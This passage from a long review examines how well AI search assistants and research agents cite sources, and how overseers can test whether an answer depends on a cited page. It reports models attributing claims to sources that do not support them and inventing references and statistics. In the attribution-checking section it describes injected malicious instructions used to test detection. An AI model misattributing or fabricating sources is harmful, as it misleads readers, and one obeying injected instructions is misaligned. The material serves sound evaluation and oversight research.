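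They expect a higher share for less famous papers, because more citers would find them directly instead of through someone else's reference list. They estimate an average of about 33% for a wider set of physics papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues, by contrast, found that authors reported knowing highly cited papers slightly better.

The evidence of copying holds up against most objections. If the 78 identical errors were due to chance, about 40% of the people who made a mistake would have had to make the same one. Some authors repeated their own misprints in later papers, and allowing for this raises the simple estimate of R from 23% to 29%. The citation database also introduced errors. Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 apparent misprints against the original articles and found that 16 of the citations were correct.

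The weak step in Simkin and Roychowdhury's argument is the inference that someone who copied a reference didn't read the paper. They argue that someone with the original at hand would have little reason to copy the reference from elsewhere, and would probably notice the misprint, but they later concede that this "can not be rigorously proved". A scientist might easily read a paper and, months later, paste the reference from a colleague's list. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 authors said they copied and pasted reference entries without checking them, while 13 of 75 said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. The groups are small and the questions cover different situations, but the answers suggest that careless copying of references is common even among people who read what they cite. Simkin and Roychowdhury also overcount readers, because they count anyone who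 took the reference from the original or a trusted database as having read the paper.

A repeated misprint is therefore strong evidence that an author relied on someone else's reference list, but much weaker evidence that the author did not rely on the cited paper. Copied misquotations are more revealing. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* reports that the sociologists Cole and Cole introduced three distortions when they quoted a passage by the philosopher Ortega y Gasset. Of seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the same passage, six repeated all three distortions. Those six papers' authors may have read Ortega, but they took the quotation from Cole and Cole.

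Fabricated references could provide a cleaner test. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) points out that some have a distinctive combination of title, authors and identifier, which would make copies easy to trace. No one yet knows whether later papers copy them. If they do, this would close the gap in Simkin and Roychowdhury's argument for those references, because the citing scientists could not have read a paper that does not exist.

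## How often AI citations support their claims

Researchers check an AI's citations much as they check a scientist's, by comparing each statement with the source it cites. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to make about 80,000 such comparisons because paying people to do it would have cost too much.

### How automated checking works

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested research agents, in which a language model searches the web many times and then writes a report with citations. Their checker works in three steps:

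1. An ordinary program splits the report into sentences and pairs each sentence with the links it cites. If a citation comes only at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it.
2. The checker fetches each cited page.
3. A judge model decides whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it backs the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. The sentence fails this last test if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention the point or leaves the matter uncertain.

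Some of these choices probably make the scores lower than they should be. The judge compares a sentence with one page at a time, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail against both, even if together they support it. And a citation at the end of a paragraph may not apply to every sentence in it.

The models that judge citations also make mistakes. When two people graded 100 of the DeepTRACE comparisons by hand, their verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with the model's. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), people classified 50 sentences by type of error. The model matched their final verdict on 76% of the sentences, for a kappa of 0.62. Two people working separately had a kappa of 0.71 with each other, so the model agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed among themselves, though 50 sentences is a small sample.

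A judge also does better if it can see more of the evidence. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for mistakes in research projects that AI agents had carried out. A model that read only the transcript of a project agreed with human experts at a kappa of 0.53. Another, which followed a fixed rubric and could open the agent's code, data and logs, reached 0.75.

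### Precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that get enough support from the sources they cite.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues illustrate their method with an answer that contains seven statements and lists five sources:

| Statement | Sources cited | Cited sources that support it |
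|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | B | B |
| 3 | A, C | none |
| 4 | B | B |
| 5 | E | E |
| 6 | D | none |
| 7 | none | none |

Four of the seven citations support their statements, so precision is 4/7, or 57%. If statement 7 is a closing remark that needs no source, recall is 4/6, or 67%, because four of the other six statements have a supporting citation.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measure "thoroughness" instead of recall. They compare every statement with every listed source, whether or not the answer cites it there, and in this example they find ten supporting pairs. The answer cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10. The figure is low partly because the answer cites the wrong source for statement 6, although another listed source supports it.

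### Search assistants

In the largest of these tests with human graders, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded 2,709 answers to news questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that the journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%.

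Besides unsupported claims, these figures count answers that could not be checked because they had no link to a specific page, including 42% of Gemini's. In other answers, the cited sources did not support the claim. Perplexity told users that the German news programme Tagesschau had called Viktor Orbán's rule authoritarian and illiberal, but the Tagesschau page it cited did not. Gemini credited several statements about the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, though none of its five sources came from CBC. The test may have encouraged these false attributions, because each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

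Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, often gave correct answers that their citations did not fully support. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test by Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models. Oumi used difficult factual questions from SimpleQA and could retrieve the summary and all its cited passages for 1,609 of them. About 91% of the summaries answered correctly, but the cited passages supported only 67% of the 4,876 claims, and 39% of the summaries were both correct and fully supported.

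The judge model read only the passages that Google's links pointed to, so it may have marked some claims as unsupported that the rest of the page would support. But reading the whole page doesn't always help. One summary said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. According to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reprinted from The New York Times, one of the summary's three sources didn't give a date, another was inexact and the third gave both years.

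Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. The errors affect the accuracy figure but not the 67% figure, for which the judge compared claims with Google's own sources. The objection about what people search for applies to both figures.

Oumi also compared summaries from before and after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. On the 158 questions it could compare, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported by their sources fell from 52% to 38%.

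### Research agents

Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models 130 research questions. Nearly all the links worked and most led to a page on the right topic, but the pages often lacked the facts. These are some of their results:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
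| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse than the versions before them, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5.

The models' citations supported their claims less often when the models could search more. Raising the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150 lowered support from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model combining more pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. The scoring may also contribute, since a model that has read more pages will probably write more sentences that draw on several of them.

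DeepTRACE tested an earlier generation of products in August 2025, using 303 questions. Among the deep research modes, citation precision was 79% for GPT-5, 72% for You.com, 62% for Copilot and 58% for Perplexity. For Gemini, the paper gives 50% in its table and 40% in its text. Citation precision was 31% for GPT-5's ordinary search mode, so how a company sets up a model can matter as much as which model it uses.

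The judge rated 97.5% of the relevant statements in Perplexity's reports as unsupported by any listed source, but it rated 58% of the citations as accurate. These results are hard to reconcile, because both can be true only if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge classified as irrelevant to the question.

The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their makers have since released others, and the rates may not hold for those. Fei and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but they sorted failures across whole research projects into 45 patterns rather than grading each citation.

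### Where errors enter a report

A research agent usually passes information through several stages, often with a different model at each. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source agents of this kind on 20 questions. Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

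To find where the errors began, the researchers compared each stage's output with its input. They counted a sentence as a hallucination if the input didn't support it. A supported sentence could still have one of three citation errors: it relied on input that had no citation, it had no citation itself, or its citations covered only part of what it relied on. The table gives the share of sampled sentences or passages with any of these errors or, for extracted passages, with essential context missing.

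| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting passages from a page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarizing one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarizing all pages from a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Writing chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The models were fairly reliable when they used one page but much less reliable when they had to combine several. This is consistent with the decline that Onweller and colleagues found as searching increased.

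Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, although the notes had the highest error rate of any stage. One reason is that much of what the earlier stages write never reaches the report. Another is that the researchers traced each error backwards from the final sentence and stopped at the first mistake they found. If the orchestrator drops a citation from a sentence that AI-Q's researcher stage had already got wrong, this method counts only the orchestrator's mistake.

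About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations. Most of the rest were citation errors, where the orchestrator had support for the sentence but mishandled the citations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of a web page. Hallucinations made up 95% of the errors for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model at every stage. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented statistic to a real source. Hirsch and colleagues think the weaker model explains this, but they did not run the same agent with a stronger one to check.

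Their method cannot detect a bad search, because it takes each stage's input as given. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that many errors start with the search. Search programs often rank pages by similarity of topic. For the claim that a treatment reduces a symptom, such a program will return studies of that treatment and symptom, including ones that found it didn't work or that investigated something else. They don't measure how often this happens, but it would help explain why so many cited pages are on topic without supporting the claim.

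Hirsch and colleagues also tried two fixes to AI-Q on 50 questions. Giving the orchestrator passages copied from the web pages, instead of the researcher's notes, raised recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. Each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gains of about five points could be partly due to chance.

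### Citing during or after writing

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares models that cite as they write with models that add citations afterward. It tests four methods of each kind on four sets of questions, claims and scientific texts, nearly always with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model.

They scored the citations against a list of correct references for each item. Coverage is the share of the listed references that appear in the answer, and correctness combines precision and recall against the list. For the most advanced method of each kind, the results were:

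| Test set | Citing while writing: coverage / correctness | Citing afterwards: coverage / correctness |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% / 21% | 75% / 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% / 12% | 78% / 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% / 27% | 99% / 26% |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 27% / 94% | 74% / 75% |

Adding citations afterwards found more of the listed references in every dataset than citing while writing. Citing while writing was clearly ahead in correctness only on FEVER, where it missed most of the listed references. People who checked a sample judged that the sources supported every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% of the answers cited during writing.

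Giving the model a search program made a larger difference than the timing of its citations. On FEVER, search raised correctness from 27% to 77% when the model cited while writing.

Grading against a fixed list of references can be unfair to a model that finds a different source that also supports the claim. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that even people chose the paper the original author had cited only 69.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for its own program.

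Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written for high-stakes work. That is reasonable if readers only want to check the claims, but the risk of post-rationalization makes it a poor choice if they also want to know where the answer came from.

### References to works that do not exist

Made-up references can't support any claim. Maxim Topaz and colleagues searched 2.5 million biomedical papers for them and published the results as a letter to The Lancet. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes their method. For each reference with an identifier from PubMed, the US database of medical articles, their program looked up the identifier and compared the article's details with those in the reference. If they didn't match, it searched four databases for the cited work. It classed the reference as fabricated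 if none contained the work, and as an error if the work existed under another identifier.

The program found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. They were in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The true number of fabricated references is probably higher than the audit's count, even though about 9% of the references the program flags are false alarms. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the audit left out references without a PubMed identifier and did not estimate how many fabrications it missed. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so the program could catch it only if the reference included one anyway. Retraction Watch mentions a report in Nature that tens of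 thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid references generated by AI. The audit couldn't determine whether language models, companies that sell fake papers, or some other source invented the references it found.

How often models invent references varies widely between models. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could not find 13 of DeepSeek's 39 references or 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33, but they found all 47 from OpenEvidence, a medical search assistant. They identified no invented references from Gemini 2.5 Pro either, though 34 of its 40 were only vague mentions of a guideline. Agents that search the web rarely give dead links. Onweller and colleagues found one in 2,159 for GPT-5.4.

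Fabrication is the easiest citation error to detect because the checker only has to find out whether the cited work exists and doesn't need to read the claim. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, researchers searched Google Scholar for each reference, then tried the authors' names and the full title, then other databases, and finally the journal's volume and issue. Anyone with a library account could do these searches, and a program can do most of them. The other errors require someone to read the source and judge what it supports, and people and models disagree on those judgments.

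### Comparing AI and human error rates

Most AI citation errors have a counterpart in research on scientists' citations. The matches below are inferred from how each field defines its errors.

| Error in an AI's answer | Closest scholarly category |
|---|---|
| The cited page lacks the claim or contradicts it | Major quotation error |
| The page supports the claim except for a detail | Minor quotation error |
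| The cited page only reports the claim from another work | Secondary quotation |
| The answer used a source but does not cite it | Omission |
| The cited work does not exist | None |

Secondary quotation seems common in AI answers. Of the 108 sources Radio-Canada counted in ChatGPT's answers to its news questions, 58% were from Wikipedia. The reviewers in *Peer-reviewed by human experts* complained that an AI-written survey of research, with 62 citations, depended on other people's summaries of the evidence. The last row of the table has no counterpart in quotation studies because they usually begin with a source that the raters can read.

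The 17% of medical quotations that are wrong can't be compared directly with the 23% to 61% of citations that failed in the leading models' research reports, because the studies used different units. Medical researchers count quotations, Onweller and colleagues count pairs of a sentence and a page, and the broadcasters graded whole answers. The choice of unit alone can change the result a great deal. In Google's summaries, a third of the claims lacked support, but more than half of the summaries contained at least one unsupported claim.

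The samples also differ. Medical quotations come from published papers, whose authors chose their own topics and whose reviewers and editors had a chance to correct errors. The AI tests mostly use questions that other researchers chose for their difficulty, and nobody edits the answers.

The error rate also depends on the grader. A judge model that can only pass or fail a sentence must fail a wrong date and an invented finding alike, whereas a medical rater would call the date a minor error. Strictness matters at least as much among human graders. In Wakeling and colleagues' survey, counting partial support as an error raised the error rate from 8% to 38%. A fair comparison would need the same graders to assess human and AI citations on similar subjects, preferably without knowing which were which.

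## Testing reliance by removing or changing a source

An overseer can use a removal test to find out whether an answer depended on a cited page. The overseer asks the model the same question with and without the page and compares the answers.

Running a model once with a source and once without it is rarely enough, because the model can answer the same question differently each time. In *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), Yuan, Yao and colleagues report that GPT-6.1 Sol switched between right and wrong on 3% of one set of questions even though its input stayed the same. Suppose a model answers "Berlin" in 90% of runs with a page and 80% without it. Ten runs with the page and ten without are too few to distinguish that difference from chance. The difference reaches two standard errors only with about 100 runs of each.

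Overseers who can read the model's probabilities don't need the repeated runs. One pass through the model gives the probability of the original answer, and a second pass without the page shows how far that probability falls.

### Scoring one source at a time

Leave-one-out turns this fall into an attribution score. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define it for a question Q, an original answer R and a context C made up of n sources, which may be documents, paragraphs or sentences. The score of source sᵢ is

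LOO(sᵢ) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ).

If removing a page lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the page scores log 3, or about 1.1. Scoring n sources takes n + 1 passes, so a context of 100 sentences needs 101.

AttriBoT is a set of shortcuts for this calculation. It reuses the computation for any text before the removed source, which saves about half the work. It can test whole paragraphs first, then sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. It can also use a smaller model from the same family to estimate the larger model's scores. Together, these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. Using a smaller model is probably the riskiest shortcut for an audit, because a small model has learned fewer facts and may need a page that the large model doesn't.

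The opposite test gives the model one source and nothing else. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its weakness with two sentences, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". A model needs both to work out that Alice is taller than Charlie, so each sentence scores low by itself. Leave-one-out works well here because removing either sentence ruins the answer, but it does badly when either of two sources would be enough by itself.

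Shapley values, which come from game theory, take both situations into account. Imagine adding the sources to an empty context one at a time, in random order. A source's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the probability of the answer when its turn comes. If v(S) is the probability of the original answer when the model sees only the set of sources S, then

φ(sᵢ) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {sᵢ}) − v(S)],

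where the sum covers every possible set S of the other sources.

An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ runs for n texts, which is 32 for five documents but about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98 sentences. Researchers therefore usually sample some of the orders, which takes about n runs per order. Wang and colleagues found that a small sample gives poor results and a large one takes a great deal of computation for long contexts. Their program, TracLLM, reduces the number of runs by scoring groups of texts, discarding the lowest-scoring groups, splitting each remaining group in half and repeating until only single texts remain.

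*TokenShapley* (2025) instead calculates Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour model, a simpler program that makes predictions from the most similar examples it has stored. Exact values are quick to compute for some such programs. But they describe similarities between the answer and the context, so an overseer can't assume that removing the highest-scoring text would change the AI's answer.

### Fitting a model to random removals

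ContextCite needs fewer runs because it removes many sources at once. In *ContextCite* (2024), Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Keep or delete each source at random, with equal probability, and record the result as a list v of ones (kept) and zeros (deleted).
2. Measure the probability p of the original answer with the reduced context, and convert it to y = log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
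3. Repeat these steps, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts y from v, and use its weights as the attribution scores.

The fitting step chooses the weights w and a constant b to minimize

Σⱼ (yⱼ − b − w·vⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|.

The first term penalizes wrong predictions. The second penalizes large weights, which makes the model "sparse" by pushing the scores of most sources to exactly zero. This suits answers that draw on only a few sources. If k of d sources matter, the number of removals needed grows roughly as k log d, so doubling the length of the context adds few removals. In one example, 32 removals were enough to identify the two sentences, out of 98 in the context, behind an answer about Antarctica. That still takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, though the runs can take place in parallel.

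Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out two ways that removing sentences from the context can mislead. If the context reads "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. And if a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the model's previous sentence, so a test of the second sentence alone may find no source, even though the birth year came from the context.

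### Checking the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues check attribution scores in two ways. The first removes the k highest-scoring sources together and measures how far the answer's log-probability falls:

Drop(k) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without the top k sources).

A larger drop means the method found sources that mattered more. The second check, the linear datamodeling score, uses a fresh set of random removals. For each removal, it adds up the scores of the remaining sources to predict the probability of the original answer. The result is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

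Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, ran both checks on four methods. For Llama 3 8B on questions about Wikipedia articles, the correlation was 0.97 for ContextCite, 0.88 for AttriBoT, 0.64 for TracLLM and 0.39 for TokenShapley. They note that each check favours the method it resembles. Leave-one-out identifies the source whose removal causes the largest drop, and ContextCite learns from the same kind of random removals that the correlation uses.

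Planting text is a more independent check, because the researchers know what caused the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in articles to make models give a wrong or useless response. ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets had only about 20 examples each. In a similar test, TracLLM found 89% of the malicious texts that an attack had added to the context.

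### When several sources contain the answer

Suppose two documents both give Berlin as Germany's capital. Either one is enough for the model to answer "Berlin" with certainty, and without them it would never give that answer. Using plain probabilities instead of logarithms, v is 0 with no documents and 1 with either or both. For document A, the scores are

- leave-one-out: v(A, B) − v(B) = 1 − 1 = 0
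- Shapley: ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A, B) − v(B)] = ½ (1) + ½ (0) = ½.

Suppose an answer depends on having at least one of two documents, A and B, and either is enough. Leave-one-out gives both documents a score of zero, because removing one leaves the other in place. Shapley values divide the credit equally between them.

If the weights also hold the answer, v(none) is 1, so every difference in the two formulas is zero and both scores are zero.

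| Situation | Probability with only document A | Leave-one-out score of A | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either document is enough | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| The answer needs both documents | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| The weights hold the answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A Shapley value of ½ therefore doesn't show whether the model could do without the document, which an overseer needs to know when deciding whether to withdraw it.

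Linear models also split the credit among copies. If there are five copies of the answer, each has a Shapley value of 1/5. A linear fit to the probabilities, without ContextCite's conversion or penalty, would give each copy only 1/16, because at least one of the other four remains in 15 out of 16 random removals. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar effect with ContextCite itself. When the context contained a copy of the relevant passage, the passage got about a third of its usual score, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0.

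TracLLM reduces the problem by averaging only the largest contributions, for instance the top 20%. In the two-document example, each document comes first in half of the orders and contributes 1 each time, so both would score 1 instead of ½. This doesn't help if the model can answer from its weights alone, because then every contribution is zero. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) instead credits a source only for what the rest of the context can't supply, so both Berlin documents would get no credit.

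Redundancy can also hide an attack. Wang and colleagues describe a context containing both a malicious instruction to answer "April 22, 2025" and a genuine article that gives the same date. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so leave-one-out may not flag the instruction.

Real documents commonly repeat facts. Yuan and colleagues examined questions about long documents such as reports and research papers. For about one in five questions, the document repeated a necessary fact outside the place marked as the source. Among financial reports, it was 14 out of 26. One survey report gave the share of voters who had noticed more mudslinging than usual (92%) in both a chart and the text on page 7, and twice more on page 34.

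They then covered up the facts in page images or blanked them out in text. When another copy of the fact was available, 76–94% of the correct answers, depending on the model, stayed correct after the marked passage was removed. Only 20–53% stayed correct when every known copy was removed too. For 41–56% of the correct answers, removing one passage would have suggested that the answer didn't depend on the document, even though removing all the copies made it wrong. Each model had only 25 to 32 such answers, but the effect was large in all four models.

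The remedy is to remove a fact everywhere it appears. Yuan and colleagues built a program that looks for copies of a fact and covers the ones it finds. It achieved 78% of the effect of covering every copy they had marked. But this only tests whether an answer depends on the fact. If two pages contain the fact, no combination of removals can show which page the model read.

In *Jevidence* (2026), Cheng, Geuter and colleagues report the same weakness in models that choose from a fixed list of answers. When one passage could change the model's choice by itself, leave-one-out found the evidence people had marked about as well as their own method did. It did worse when the evidence was duplicated or the model could answer without the context.

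### Training the answer into the weights

Researchers usually don't know which facts a model learned in training. Trinh and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on a chosen set of cybersecurity texts and comparing the trained models with the originals. Training raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions asked without any context from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. They also trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B. When they supplied context, each question came with six relevant passages, three from the training texts and three from texts they had held back.

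They first tested the attribution methods on the original models. For each question, they took the passages with the highest scores and measured the model's accuracy with all six passages, with none, with only the top ones, and with everything except the top ones. From these they calculated

- sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)
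- necessity = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none).

Suppose accuracy is 50% with no passages, 90% with all six, 80% with only the top passage and 85% with only the other five. Sufficiency is then 30/40, or 0.75, and necessity is 5/40, or about 0.13. The top passage alone provides most of the benefit, but the others can largely replace it.

A third measure, consistency, compares how a method ranks the passages before and after training. Agreement on the top passage counts for half of this score, overlap between the top two for a quarter, and so on. These are the results when only the top passage counts for sufficiency and necessity:

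| Method | Qwen3-8B: sufficiency / necessity / consistency | Qwen3-32B: sufficiency / necessity / consistency |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.53 / 0.21 / 0.39 | 0.57 / 0.07 / 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.49 / 0.19 / 0.42 | 0.62 / 0.05 / 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.51 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 0.56 / 0.07 / 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.86 / 0.44 / 0.34 | 0.86 / 0.25 / 0.37 |

TracLLM was usually best at finding passages that were sufficient and necessary, but its rankings were among the least consistent. Redundancy could explain the low necessity scores for Qwen3-32B, since all six passages were chosen for their relevance to the same question.

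Across all three models, consistency ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33, so some of the methods' rankings were barely more consistent than chance. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the scores depend on the model's existing knowledge. That is likely, but they don't report how much the rankings would change after training on unrelated text, so some of the instability may come from retraining in general.

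The sufficiency and necessity scores are also less precise than they look. Both are divided by the accuracy gained from the full context. The paper doesn't report that gain, and a small one would magnify any noise. For Llama 3 8B, every score for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM is a multiple of one eighth, so the gain was either small or coarsely rounded. TracLLM's necessity score for that model even fell from 0.75 to 0.38 when the researchers removed the top two passages instead of one.

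Finally, Trinh and colleagues tested whether the scores could be used to distinguish knowledge in the weights from knowledge in the context. They adapted each method to label high-scoring passages "context" and low-scoring ones "weights", then compared the labels with the texts each passage came from. The best result, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B, was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

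The Berlin example explains why this test was so hard to pass. The researchers used only questions that the trained model could answer without any context, so removing a passage would change little, whichever set of texts it came from. Their labels also don't show what the model used, because a model may read a passage from its context even though it saw the same passage in training.

### Whether a supporting passage should score highly

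Trinh and colleagues consider the change in scores a fault. They think a passage that contributes to an answer still contributes after the model has learned the same fact, so its score should stay high.

This is reasonable if the score is meant to measure support. In their example, a programmer asks about a command in an old version of a software library, and the context includes the correct documentation. If the model already learned the command in training, the documentation may get a low score even though it is still relevant, and a system that discards low-scoring text would throw away what the programmer needs to check the answer.

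If the score is meant to measure dependence, however, it should fall when the model could have given the same answer without the source. The hospital with the retracted paper, for instance, needs a low score for any recommendation the model would have made without that paper. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this behaviour because their method looks for what caused an answer, though they called it potentially unintuitive. Trinh and colleagues adopt the same causal definition and test necessity by removing a passage, so a passage isn't necessary if the model can answer without it.

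The trained model may still copy the answer from the passage, or it may have stopped using the passage because it now recalls the answer. A stable score would correctly reflect the model's internal use of the passage in the first case but not in the second, and removing the passage can't show which case applies.

As Trinh and colleagues point out, a low score is ambiguous, because the passage may be irrelevant or the model may be able to produce the same information without it. Running the model once more without any sources helps to separate these explanations. If the answer stays the same, low scores are not evidence that the passages are irrelevant, and someone has to check separately whether the passages support the answer.

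### Changing what a source says

An overseer can also alter a source so that it contradicts what the model learned in training. In the Berlin example, the overseer would rewrite both documents to give Bonn as the capital. If the model then answers "Bonn", the documents determined its answer, even though it would still have answered "Berlin" with both documents removed.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used this method on six small models in *Cited but Unused*. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, they classed the claim as coming from the context. If it repeated the original, they classed it as coming from memory. They set aside answers that gave neither number or both, except when the model reported the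 false number while objecting to it. They classed those claims as coming from the context.

The share of claims from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). It was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The clearest cases of reliance that removal misses involve facts the model already knew. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original number for 220 claims without any passages, so a removal test would have found little or no dependence on them. But when the passages contained a false number, the model gave that number for 191 of the 220 claims (87%).

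Abbas and colleagues also tested whether removal scores could identify claims the model made from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on. They argue that removing a passage takes away support for every possible answer, while inserting a false number makes the model choose between two.

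Removing the whole context and measuring how the model's probabilities changed at the disputed number gave a better signal, with an average score of 0.79. But this signal mostly detected what the model knew. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell to 0.65 on claims the model could answer from its weights.

Altering a source has its own weakness, because it creates a conflict between the page and the model's memory that was not there in the original run. The test shows which one the model follows when they conflict, but the model may behave differently when they agree. For example, a model might compare each date on the page with its memory, copy the ones that look right and reject the others. It would have used the original page, but because it rejects the altered date, the test would class the answer as coming from memory.

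The measured rate also depends partly on how believable the false date is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% when it was 18 to 40 years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off.

A careless edit can also distort the result. Abbas and colleagues at first left passage titles unchanged, so a page headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text. A model that answered "2016" might have read it in the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory. Fixing this roughly halved the measured rates.

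Larger models may also detect the change. In about a quarter of all cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number but added that the source seemed wrong, while the smaller Qwen models almost never did this. Much larger models would probably detect changes more often, so their answers from altered pages might not show how they use ordinary ones. An overseer can make the changes less conspicuous by keeping them small. The method also needs a fact that is easy to replace, and in two of the three sets of questions, only about a fifth of the answers contained a suitable number.

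## Measuring reliance from a model's internals

If a model gives the same answer with and without a page, removing the page can't show whether the model copied the answer from it. The model's internal calculations may hold more evidence, but an overseer needs the model's weights or the developer's help to examine them, because companies that sell access over the internet usually return only text and perhaps some probabilities.

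A language model is a stack of layers. As the model processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers called the token's hidden state. Part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, including those of any retrieved page. Another part, the feed-forward network, works on each token separately and supplies most of the facts the model learned in training. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as the model's way of reading and the feed-forward network as its way of recalling. Whatever an answer takes from a page must pass through attention, so it may leave traces there or in the hidden states.

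### Tracing an answer with gradients

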